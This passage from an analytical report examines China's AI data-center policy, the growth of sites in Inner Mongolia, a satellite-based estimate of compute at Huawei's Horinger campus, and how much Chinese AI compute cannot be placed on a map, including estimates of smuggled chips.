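Rules like these push storage and other low-value work out of a city but leave room for AI companies that can pay.

Some western provinces also subsidise electricity for large data centers that use Chinese chips. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports subsidies of up to 50% in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. The subsidies help Chinese chipmakers find customers while US export controls keep the best foreign chips out. Tao also reports that newer guidelines require any data center with government support to use only domestic chips.

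These subsidies save less than they seem to. The NDRC justified the programme partly on the grounds that electricity can account for 70% of a data center's operating costs, but operating costs exclude the chips and the building. *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, a July 2026 article by Irene and Nick for the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites an estimate that electricity makes up only about 5% of the total cost of a 400 MW site over three years. By that estimate, halving the electricity price would save about 2.5% of the total. Losing more than that share of working time to poor connections or a shortage of technicians would cancel out the saving.

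Whether a site can get enough power probably matters more than its price, as it does in the United States. The Star reports that in some parts of China the grid connection takes longer to build than the data center. The research firm BloombergNEF ranks the Yangtze River Delta as China's most competitive region for data centers, but expects high electricity costs and energy quotas to limit growth there.

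### What moved west and what stayed in the east

Storage was among the easiest work to move. According to Hanso, the Beijing Information and Telecommunication Association found in 2025 that customers often used western data centers for storage instead of computing. Some analysts started calling the programme "Eastern Data, Western Storage". The association put occupancy in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters at 34% to 41%, below the 50% that the government wanted before a city planned more data centers.

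Western data centers already had too few customers before the programme began in 2022, but it gave local governments a reason to build more. MERICS's *Oceans of data lift all boats*, an early analysis from a German research institute, warned that Zhongwei's data centers could become "white elephants" if customers were reluctant to use them. Zhongwei now pays incentives to builders only after they have found customers and installed the equipment.

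An occupied rack may also do little work. Irene and Nick describe an AI computing center in a western city where fewer than half of the racks held servers, and those servers ran at less than 30% of their capacity. The center was therefore doing less than 15% of the work it had room for:

0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

A state newspaper chose this center as an example of waste, so it is probably more wasteful than most. Still, an analyst who estimated the number of servers from the building's cooling equipment might have arrived at a figure at least twice the actual number.

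Poor network links deter customers. Qingyang is 255 km from Xi'an, but the Beijing association found that data from Qingyang went west to Lanzhou and then south-east to Xi'an. Yang and He had reported in 2022 that a direct link connected Qingyang and Xi'an, so that link apparently did not carry all the traffic.

Long-distance lines are also expensive. Hanso gives the rent for a private line of one gigabit per second as about 160,000 yuan a month, which can be 75% of the cost of a computing task. At full use, such a line carries about 324 terabytes a month, so each terabyte costs:

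160,000 yuan ÷ 324 ≈ 490 yuan

This adds up quickly for a company that processes video but is almost nothing for a chatbot, because a terabyte can hold more than 150 million replies of a thousand words.

According to Tao, the most advanced AI facilities stayed mainly in the largest and richest cities, while many western sites still concentrated on storage and general-purpose computing. Irene and Nick cite a 2025 ranking of provinces and major cities by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. The top ten, in order, were Hebei, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Seven of these are in the east. Gansu and Ningxia, which each have a hub, were not in the top ten.

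Irene and Nick conclude that companies mostly moved to cheaper land near the rich eastern cities, for example from Beijing into Hebei. This fairly describes much of the list, although moving data centers out of the big cities was part of the policy from the start. Their suggestion that the western data centers mainly serve local users is less convincing, because Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, which rank above Shanghai and Beijing, are unlikely to need so much computing for their own residents and businesses.

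A shortage of skilled workers in the interior may have kept some projects in the east. Irene and Nick cite a 2021 report that found that 87.5% of data center staff were in north, east and south China. This is stronger evidence of a shortage in Guizhou or Gansu than in Inner Mongolia, which Chinese statistics usually include in north China.

Hanso gives the programme more credit, arguing that its computing power helps DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, train and run its models. The evidence is a February 2025 city government notice about the launch of DeepSeek's model on the Wuhu cluster. DeepSeek's R1 model was already famous in January, so the notice shows that Wuhu ran a finished model, not that DeepSeek trained it there. Wuhu is also in one of the eastern hubs.

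### The recent growth in Inner Mongolia

More than half of the data center capacity that Chinese developers are planning or building is now in the north and northwest, according to a BloombergNEF study reported by The Star. BloombergNEF expects this region to overtake Beijing, Shanghai and the other established centers by 2028. By 2030 it could have a third of the country's operating capacity.

Much of the construction is in Ulanqab, a city of fewer than two million people in Inner Mongolia, about 350 km northwest of Beijing. *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that developers have signed up for 109 projects in one industrial zone there and have built 720,000 racks, of which 460,000 (64%) are in operation.

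These cannot all be racks like Nvidia's, since 720,000 of those would need more than 72 GW. Qingyang's development plan counts standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts. If Ulanqab uses the same unit, the racks in operation have a capacity of:

460,000 × 2.5 kW = 1.15 GW

This is close to the IT power of Colossus 2, but it covers many data centers, and some of the racks probably hold ordinary servers.

Xinhua puts the computing capacity of the whole of Inner Mongolia at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, nearly four times as much as two years earlier. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second. Xinhua doesn't state the precision, but the national figures that Tao reports use 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100's peak speed is about 0.99 petaflops. On that basis, the total is:

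363,000 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 367,000 H100-equivalents

The region would then have about a quarter of the compute of Colossus 2 alone, including the Huawei site at Horinger.

Companies are building several much larger sites. Envision, a green technology company, opened a campus in Ulanqab on 6 August 2026, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). The campus is planned to have a capacity of 2 GW when finished, but that figure does not show how much was running on opening day. DeepSeek and Z.AI, another Chinese AI developer, are each building a data center of a gigawatt or more in the area.

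DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at its site, people familiar with the project told Bloomberg, according to TechNode. They would be one of the largest known groups of Huawei AI chips but would fill only part of the site. DeepSeek had not yet installed the chips at the time of the report, and the timing depends on how many Huawei can make.

DeepSeek intends to run its models for users on these chips and currently has no plans to train on them. This reverses the division of labour that officials expected. The Star lists model training among the jobs that can move west, while the 2021 plan listed AI inference among the jobs that need a quick response.

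Ulanqab can handle both because it is close to the capital. Xinhua reports a network delay to Beijing of less than 5 milliseconds, a quarter of what the plan allows for a cluster. The boom there is partly consistent with Irene and Nick's argument that companies want cheap land within reach of a rich city. The boom is much weaker evidence that remote clusters such as Zhongwei or Qingyang will fill up.

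Chongqing's municipal government plans to support companies that build AI clusters of ten thousand chips or more in Xinjiang, in China's far northwest (*重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案*, 2026). It wants these clusters to become a low-cost "token factory" (tokens are the fragments of text that language models process).

The new boom could leave more buildings empty. According to BloombergNEF, large projects now need national approval before construction, which should limit speculation. Tom's Hardware reports that the authorities are also planning a national network to sell unused computing power, but slow connections and incompatible chips make this difficult.

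### Whether protection from attack was a motive

A data center in Inner Mongolia or Guizhou is harder to reach from the Pacific than one in Shanghai, but the main public documents do not list protection from attack among the programme's aims. In the 2021 plan, the government promised to "ensure the security of infrastructure and data", but the specific measures concern encryption, data leaks and unusual data flows. A 2023 plan for computing infrastructure similarly refers to "network, application, and production chain security", in CSET's translation.

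The closest thing to an official security motive is a remark by Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, which coordinates much of the programme. In the South China Morning Post's *China is spending billions on a national computing network*, Liu warned of risks from "regional network failures, power outages and extreme situations". "Extreme situations" could include attacks as well as earthquakes. Liu was also describing a danger of concentrating computing power, which the programme itself does by gathering data centers in clusters. His warning is a reason to protect the clusters but does not explain why they are inland.

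Foreign analysts have emphasised the security argument more. In the French academic article *« Données à l’Est, calcul à l’Ouest »*, Opalinski (2026) writes that Chinese officials have at times presented computing power as critical to national security in "extreme scenarios". But Opalinski treats the programme mainly as regional planning, through which the state relieves pressure on the crowded east, uses the west's resources and strengthens its control over digital infrastructure.

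Others focus on how the armed forces could use the compute. The South China Morning Post commentary *How China’s national computing network will be a game changer* predicted that the programme would strengthen China's military. Hanso suggests that the data centers might support AI on the battlefield and cites an article about such uses on a Chinese military website. The article shows that the military is interested in AI, but not that it uses these data centers. Military use also wouldn't explain their location, since the armed forces could use chips in Shanghai just as well.

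Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argue that data centers inside large countries such as the United States and China have some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. They do not claim that China moved its data centers inland for this reason.

Protection from attack is at most an inferred motive for moving data centers inland. The choice of sites gives it little support, because three of the eight hubs are around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and much of the newest construction is only 350 km from Beijing. If protection had been the main aim, planners would probably have put more of the compute deep in the interior and spread it over more places. Some officials may still have seen protection as an advantage, and the government would have little reason to publish such a motive.

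## Horinger, Inner Mongolia: measuring a Chinese AI data center from orbit

Official Chinese figures usually cover whole provinces or industrial zones, so they don't show how much AI compute a particular building holds. Epoch AI has estimated the compute at a campus that Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, is building in the Horinger New Area, a development district near Inner Mongolia's capital, Hohhot. The campus has about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, according to Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), which condenses a report Epoch AI published on 6 November. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the campus's IT power as 170 MW.

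The site was public knowledge, and China Daily's *Huawei Cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* reported that it would become Huawei's biggest computing hub in north China. Horinger was harder to measure than Abilene, where Epoch AI could check its estimates against the developer's own figures for power and chips. For Horinger, Epoch AI relied mainly on seven high-resolution satellite images, supplemented by company documents and a local government notice.

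### Which buildings hold AI chips

Builders began clearing land in October 2023, after an official ceremony, and demolished villages to make room. They worked in three zones at once, which Epoch AI calls West, South and North. The three-storey data center buildings look nearly identical across the zones, so an analyst can't tell from their shape which ones hold AI chips.

The rooftop cooling equipment is more informative. In an image from 18 August 2026, one building in the North zone has three cooling towers and several small air-cooled chillers, and its neighbour has no visible cooling equipment. Two buildings in the South zone have many more units of both kinds. The North buildings could not cool many AI racks. They might have been unfinished, but their cooling equipment had not changed for at least six months. If Huawei converts them to AI later, it will have to add cooling that a satellite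 can see.

Cottier and Bye used Huawei documents to find out what the servers in the other two zones do. The documents describe "hypernode" servers designed mainly for training and running large models. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably also has other users.

That left four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling: Buildings 1 and 2 in the West zone, and Buildings 4 and 5 in the South zone. Epoch AI's cooling model gives them a combined IT power capacity of 286 MW.

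### Signs that a building is running

Epoch AI first checks that a building looks finished, with its cooling units, generators and car park in place and no construction going on around it. It then looks for activity.

One sign that the cooling fans are running is coloured "ghosts", or motion artifacts, around them. A satellite camera records the colours of an image a fraction of a second apart. When software combines the colours, still objects line up, but turning fan blades don't because they have moved between recordings.

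Another sign is water vapour. A working cooling tower blows out warm, damp air, and in cold weather some of the moisture condenses into a visible cloud. On 5 March 2026, there seemed to be vapour above some of Building 1's towers but none above Building 4's, where a crane was still standing. The comparison is useful because both buildings had the same weather. On a hot, dry day, a tower at full load might show no cloud.

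Parked cars were another clue, as at Abilene. In May 2026, Epoch AI saw some in front of Building 4, between the main building and its backup generators.

The table shows how Epoch AI combined these signs. The last two dates are forecasts.

| Date | Building added | Main evidence | Total IT power | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | 1 | Finished exterior, turning fans | 42 MW | 19,000 |
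| 12 May 2026 | 4 | Finished exterior, turning fans, parked cars | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| 18 August 2026 | 5 | Finished exterior, turning fans | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| 22 December 2026 | 2 | Local notice of completion, plus three months | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| 17 February 2028 | 6 | Construction times of similar buildings | 351 MW | 141,000 |

The first three dates are those of the images, so each building could have started weeks or months earlier.

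Operators also run fans during tests, so spinning fans do not prove that a building is full of working chips. Epoch AI has treated this sign differently at two of Meta's American sites. At Huntsville, a few fans at one building showed colour artifacts, but construction continued nearby and Epoch AI counted no operating capacity (*Meta Huntsville*). At Eagle Mountain, many fans showed them and there were cars at the entrances, which Epoch AI called strong evidence that two buildings were running (*Meta Eagle Mountain*).

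Horinger falls between these cases, since only some of the fans showed artifacts. The evidence is strongest for Building 1, where vapour confirmed the earlier sign nine months later, and weakest for Building 5, which supplies about half of the campus's estimated compute. If Building 5's fans were turning only for tests in August, the campus had 87 MW and 41,000 H100-equivalents that month.

Building 2 looked structurally complete in June 2026 but has shown no sign of operation. A local government notice said a "completion acceptance filing" took place around 23 September and called it a critical step toward operation. Epoch AI allows three more months to install servers, which may be too short. Building 4 was complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, but Epoch AI did not count it as running until 15 months later.

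### From cooling capacity to chips

To allow for empty racks, Epoch AI multiplies the cooling model's result by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area. For the four finished buildings:

286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

Leaving out Building 2, which takes up about 46 MW of this, gives roughly 170 MW for the three buildings that are running.

Epoch AI estimated which chips the buildings hold from its estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after they are sold. It estimated that Building 1 has a mix of Ascend 910C and older Ascend 910B chips, and that the other buildings have only 910Cs. The total is about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, with about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip.

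Huawei's disclosures put the 910C at about 0.76 H100-equivalents. The number is the same as the occupancy rate only by coincidence. The 910Cs then provide nearly all of the compute:

105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents

The older chips bring the total to about 81,000.

Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have received more than a tenth of them, a plausible share for one of the company's main sites. This comparison suggests that enough chips existed, but it doesn't show that Huawei sent them to Horinger.

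Different evidence supports the forecast for Building 6. It can reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips and will use Huawei's Ascend 950 series. Given the date, Epoch AI assumes the 950DT version and again fills 76% of the places. It has an 8-bit speed of about one quadrillion operations per second, half that of an H100, so the building adds:

100,000 × 0.76 × 0.5 = 38,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's own figure is about 37,000. It estimated the opening date by averaging two projections, one based on the roughly two years that earlier buildings took and the other on the 550 days it expects a similar Huawei building in Wuhu to take.

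### Seven percent of the compute on 18% of the power

Cottier and Bye compare Horinger with Colossus 2, using the August figures for the Memphis site of 1,112,000 H100-equivalents and 946 MW:

81,000 ÷ 1,112,000 ≈ 7% of the compute

170 ÷ 946 ≈ 18% of the power

Horinger therefore needs about two and a half times as much power for the same compute. Epoch AI's newer estimate for Colossus 2 lowers the shares to 5.5% of the compute and 14% of the power but hardly changes the ratio between them.

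The ratio follows from the chip specifications used in the estimate, not from anything Epoch AI measured at Horinger. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an earlier analysis of the hardware, offers some support, finding that Huawei's large system of 910C chips performs 2.6 times fewer operations per watt than Nvidia's GB200 NVL72.

These are peak speeds. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to fall further behind in real use because Nvidia's software is more mature. But H100-equivalents don't account for memory, which often limits how fast a chip can answer users' questions. The 950DT is slower at arithmetic than the 910C but has about 25% more memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory), so Building 6 may be more useful for running models than the figure of 38,000 H100-equivalents suggests.

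### Why inefficient chips make a site easier to see

A site with less efficient chips uses more power for the same compute, so it needs more cooling, larger substations and more backup generators, all of which are visible from above.

Two other Chinese sites help show the size of the effect. The data center operator VNET has a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, that the internet company ByteDance may use. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) assumes the campus has the same 910C chips as Horinger. According to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026), Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, near Beijing, probably uses the H20, which Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls.

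| Site | Main chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, August 2026 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| VNET, Ulanqab | Huawei 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 1.8 |
| Huawei, Horinger | Huawei 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 |
| Horinger Building 6, planned | Huawei 950DT | 135 MW | 37,000 | 3.6 |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 5.3 |

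If Huawei wanted to match the August compute of Colossus 2 with the chips now at Horinger, it would need:

1,112,000 × 2.1 kW ≈ 2.3 GW

The four finished buildings at Horinger have an average capacity of about 72 MW, so this would take more than 30 buildings of that size, even with every rack full. One unconfirmed report suggests the campus could eventually have 50 buildings.

Huawei's approach also takes more floor space because it makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips across 16 racks, or about 18 H100-equivalents per rack if the chips are 910Cs. An Nvidia rack with 72 chips, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, has about 180. A site using the Huawei system would therefore need about ten times as many racks for the same compute.

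The gap in performance per megawatt may grow. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, the generation in Colossus 2. If that held for the 8-bit arithmetic Epoch AI uses, a Rubin site could match Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents with about 13 MW. An observer could easily overlook a 13 MW building, whereas Horinger's three running buildings have cooling for more than 220 MW.

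Even when a site is easy to find, its compute can be hard to estimate from its power. Horinger and Zhangbei have almost the same estimated power, but Horinger has two and a half times the compute. An analyst who knew only the power, and had to guess whether the chips were H20s or the ones in Colossus 2, could estimate anywhere from 32,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents at either site. The chips are less uncertain at Horinger, because Huawei is very likely to use its own.

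### What would change the estimate

Cottier and Bye give a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The occupancy rate is one of the weaker assumptions because it describes a whole district. Hohhot's data center projects include ones for telecom operators, financial institutions and the China Meteorological Administration, according to China Daily. These may fill up at a different rate from a campus owned by a chipmaker. Huawei could give its own site priority, or leave racks empty and sell the scarce chips to customers.

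If every rack in the three buildings were full, Horinger would have about 224 MW and 107,000 H100-equivalents. If 40% were full, close to what a Beijing industry association found in three other western clusters, it would have about 89 MW and 43,000. Epoch AI also assumes that a building with 76% of its racks in use has 76% of its power in use, which would be wrong if some of those racks held ordinary servers.

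The cooling estimate could also be wrong. Epoch AI's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4, and Huawei may have installed spare cooling, as Google seems to have done in Omaha.

The mix of Ascend chips matters less. Huawei began mass-producing the 950PR, another version of the 950, in early 2026, so some could have reached Building 5 by August. If that building held the same number of chips but all were 950PRs, the campus total would fall from 81,000 to about 68,000 H100-equivalents. A chip count from Huawei would settle most of these questions, and electricity records would at least show how much power the campus uses.

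None of this changes the main finding of the comparison, because even 141,000 H100-equivalents would be only 13% of the compute Colossus 2 had in August. Epoch AI also doesn't expect Horinger to catch up. It projects that the campus will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which is 8% of the 1,824,000 it projected in August for Colossus 2 in early 2027.

### Whether Horinger is among China's largest

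Horinger is harder to rank within China because the leading sites there are closer in size. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs, studied several of the biggest candidates in detail, and concluded that only the VNET campus and Huawei's site in Wuhu were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

For VNET, "slightly" seems too weak, since Epoch AI's estimate of 123,000 H100-equivalents is about 50% higher than its estimate for Horinger. But much of that gap may come from the method, because Epoch AI's entry for the VNET campus mentions no reduction for empty racks. If 76% of the racks there were in use, VNET's 221 MW would fall to 168 MW, almost exactly Horinger's figure. The table also shows different power use per H100-equivalent at the two sites, although Epoch AI assumes the same main chip at both. It is therefore uncertain which site has more compute.

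Envision's campus in Ulanqab would be far larger than either if it were full. China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that Envision designed it for one million AI chips and one million petaflops. If the official figures are right, it can't have been full when it opened in August, because one million petaflops is nearly three times the total for all of Inner Mongolia that month. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 1.5 million AI chips for all its customers in 2026.

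The same official total, roughly 367,000 H100-equivalents, limits how many sites in the region could be as large as Horinger. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger and the VNET campus together have 204,000, which leaves 163,000 for all the other sites, enough for at most two of Horinger's size. This limit doesn't apply to the rest of China, and it holds only if the official total includes private data centers.

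It is therefore reasonable to call Horinger one of the largest known AI data centers in China, but not the largest. Its ranking may also fall soon. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Ulanqab, which would provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents, as much as Horinger has now.

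## How much of China's AI compute cannot be placed on a map

Public estimates for individual Chinese sites add up to only about a tenth of the AI compute thought to be in the country. Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, while China as a whole probably has a few million. Analysts estimate the national total by counting chips, using sales records, customs data and court cases, so they don't need to know where each chip is. To make a map, they have to find buildings and work out what each one holds.

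### Counting the chips

Aqib Zakaria made one of the most detailed counts in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up chips from four sources.

| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Designed by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
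| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

Zakaria's total is about 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion article in ChinaTalk reached the same total by estimating how much compute Chinese AI companies need, though its author admits to a lot of guesswork. The rented chips are not in China, so a map of the country should leave them out:

460,000 + 452,000 + 904,000 ≈ 1.8 million

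Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) leads to nearly the same figure. It puts smuggled compute at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and its other figures imply about 1.2 million more from legal imports and domestic production, for a total of about 1.9 million. Zakaria took many of the sales figures from Epoch AI, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two estimates were independent.

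An official Chinese figure is a more independent check. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a speech on the National Data Administration's website that put China's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. But Tao gives an official total of only 788,000 petaflops for June 2025, so either China doubled its compute in six months or the government changed what it counts.

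Domestic production is hard to count too. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, collects estimates for 2025 that range from 200,000 AI chips for all of China, according to the US Commerce Department, to 400,000 for Huawei alone, according to people familiar with its plans. It also cites an estimate that Huawei could make 1.5 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) that year but finish no more than 300,000 chips, because it lacked advanced memory. An estimate of data center capacity based on the number of dies would therefore be too high.

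### What share has no known location

The earlier sections gave figures for three Chinese sites: 123,000 H100-equivalents at VNET's campus in Ulanqab, 81,000 at Horinger and 32,000 at Alibaba's site in Zhangbei. Cottier and Bye expect Huawei's campus in Wuhu to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so 100,000 is a reasonable guess. That would bring the total for the four sites to about 336,000.

These are mostly figures for 2026, while the chip counts above stop around the end of 2025. A rough total for late 2026 can be worked out from Epoch AI's database. Its 99 sites have 15.7 GW of IT power, or about 15.7 million H100-equivalents at one kilowatt each. If they hold 46% of the world's AI compute, the world has about 34 million. Customs and production data suggest that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, according to Epoch AI:

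15.7 million ÷ 0.46 × 0.10 ≈ 3.4 million

The 46% figure has a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, and that uncertainty alone would put the Chinese total anywhere from 2.0 to 5.2 million. Customs records may also miss some smuggled chips.

Other Chinese sites may have public estimates, though they are probably smaller than Horinger. The table's last column allows for ten more sites with 40,000 H100-equivalents each, about half as many as Horinger has.

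| Total in China | Unlocated, with four known sites | Unlocated, with ten more |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million (end of 2025) | 81% | 59% |
| 3.4 million (late 2026) | 90% | 78% |

The best single estimate is that about 90% of China's AI compute cannot be placed on a map. The estimate in the first row is probably too low because it compares sites in 2026 with an older, smaller stock of chips.

"Unlocated" here means no public estimate assigns the chips to a particular building. Their owners know where they are, and the Chinese government and foreign intelligence agencies may know too. Many of the buildings probably already appear on somebody's map, but without a figure for the AI chips inside.

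### Why the map has bigger gaps in China

Epoch AI's database covers a much larger share of AI compute in the United States than in China. If every site in it were American, it would hold 0.46 ÷ 0.72, or 64%, of US compute. The true share is somewhat lower because the database includes sites in other countries, but it is still several times China's roughly 10%.

China's AI compute is hard to locate partly because fewer permits are public. Epoch AI says that without permits it can't forecast a site's development as far ahead. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data to compare countries, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. It left China out of its chart of planned AI clusters because too little is known about Chinese plans.

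Company accounts are also less helpful for China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that the biggest tenant of Chinese data centers does not file US annual reports and that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Most of the original documents are in Chinese.

Satellite images are also harder to interpret in China, partly because many Chinese substations are inside buildings. Many campuses, including Horinger, mix AI chips with ordinary servers, so it is hard to estimate a campus's AI compute from its size. The tenants are often unknown too. Epoch AI lists Alibaba as only the "likely" user of Alibaba's own site at Zhangbei.

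Estimates of compute can be uncertain even when a site's location is known. Epoch AI had two high-resolution images of Zhangbei. In the second, from December 2025, some chillers on two of the newer buildings seemed to have snow in their fan openings. Warm air from a working chiller would have melted the snow, so those chillers were probably off. Epoch AI assumed that all three newer buildings would be ready by 3 January 2026 and doubled its estimate from 16,000 to 32,000 H100-equivalents. No later image confirms this assumption.

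Epoch AI accepts smaller data centers abroad than in the United States to make its database more balanced. This improves coverage of China, but the number of Chinese sites is a poor measure of how much compute the database includes. Epoch AI also leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024. By Zakaria's count, Chinese companies bought A100, A800 and H800 chips equivalent to about 217,000 H100s between 2020 and 2023, and many of those chips are probably in these older data centers.

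Some information is missing on purpose. In an older public dataset of AI clusters, Epoch AI anonymised the Chinese entries and rounded their figures.

### Why counts of sites don't settle the question

Lists of Chinese data centers are much longer than the list of sites with compute estimates. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the non-profit Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), says that China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centers by mid-2024. American commentators often quote this number, which originally came from a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government.

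"Built or announced" is a loose category, and later accounts tend to make it looser. *New report details China’s push to dominate artificial intelligence* (Erwin, 2025) repeats the phrase but then describes the facilities as "packed with high-performance processors", which can't be true of any where construction hasn't started.

Most of the sites must also be small. Strider and SCSP identified more than 750 exaflops of projected computing capacity, or 750,000 petaflops. If this refers to 16-bit arithmetic and to the same 250 sites, the average is:

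750,000 ÷ 250 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 3,000 H100-equivalents

Horinger has as much compute as 27 such sites. A researcher who found 100 average ones would still have located less than a tenth of China's compute.

Other lists use different definitions. Hanso reports 633 large data centers in China in 2023 but only 60 "intelligent computing centers", the Chinese term for sites built for AI. Everlyn and colleagues have mapped more than 1,000 data centers of all kinds, with over 24 GW of combined capacity. They also found that published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

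Even a specific, locally approved plan for a data center doesn't show that its owner ever got the chips. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes projects mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in China's far west. US rules at the time barred exports of these chips, the H100 and H200, to China, so the builders would have had to get them from smugglers. The plans called for nearly as many chips as the 140,000 that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates smugglers brought into China in all of 2024. The US government has since licensed some H200 exports to China, according to Epoch AI.

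### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are the hardest part of the Chinese total to count and are probably hard to locate too, because buyers have good reason not to disclose them. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) argues that smuggling has been large enough to significantly undermine US export controls. Epoch AI estimates the scale of the smuggling in two ways.

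The first method starts with public allegations that chips left the legal supply chain. The allegations cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, worth about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, of which Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but this is unproven.

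Epoch AI discounts doubtful allegations and then adds an allowance for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that investigators and journalists have found 25% of smuggled chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. For example, 100,000 detected chips would imply a total of 400,000 at a 25% detection rate, but only 125,000 at 80%. Epoch AI based the assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be a good guide to chip smuggling.

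The second method counts sellers inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles to get about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Trade statistics support the idea that smuggling is substantial. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. But some of the servers may have been ordinary ones, and the two countries may classify goods differently.

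Many smuggled chips probably ended up in small groups. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. At Colossus 1's power per chip, 300 H100s need about 0.4 MW, so they would take up only a small part of an ordinary data center. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips, which makes building one riskier.

A well-connected buyer could still gather more chips. Epoch AI's list of cases includes a $120 million order of about 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation.

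### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

Chinese companies also rent AI chips in other countries, which US export rules generally allow. Zakaria estimates that they rent about a million H100-equivalents, more than any of the three sources of compute inside China provides. According to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Russian trade publication ServerNews in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), the figure is about one million for 2026 and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

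Both figures are uncertain because cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of nine million. The upper bound is high because American cloud companies own most of the world's AI compute, and outsiders can't identify the renters of much of it.

The chips that Chinese companies use abroad are often easier to place on a map than the ones in China, though an observer who finds the building may not know who is using it. In December 2025 McGuire wrote that there was no evidence that any Chinese company both owned and operated a data center abroad with a large cluster of AI chips. Chinese firms rent space on other companies' clusters. The biggest uncertainty in Zakaria's estimate is an Oracle cluster that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, and Epoch AI already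 lists two large data centers in the same area.

Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use this compute for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such a long distance. That seems mistaken, since only the links between the chips need to be fast. A ChinaTalk reader suggested that Chinese rules against sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

### Whether the gap could hide a large project

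All of the unlocated compute could be in known buildings. At two kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which is typical of Huawei's current chips, the 3.4 million unlocated H100-equivalents would need 6.8 GW. The data centers that Everlyn and colleagues have mapped have more than three times that capacity. The average would be about 3,000 H100-equivalents in each of the roughly 1,000 facilities.

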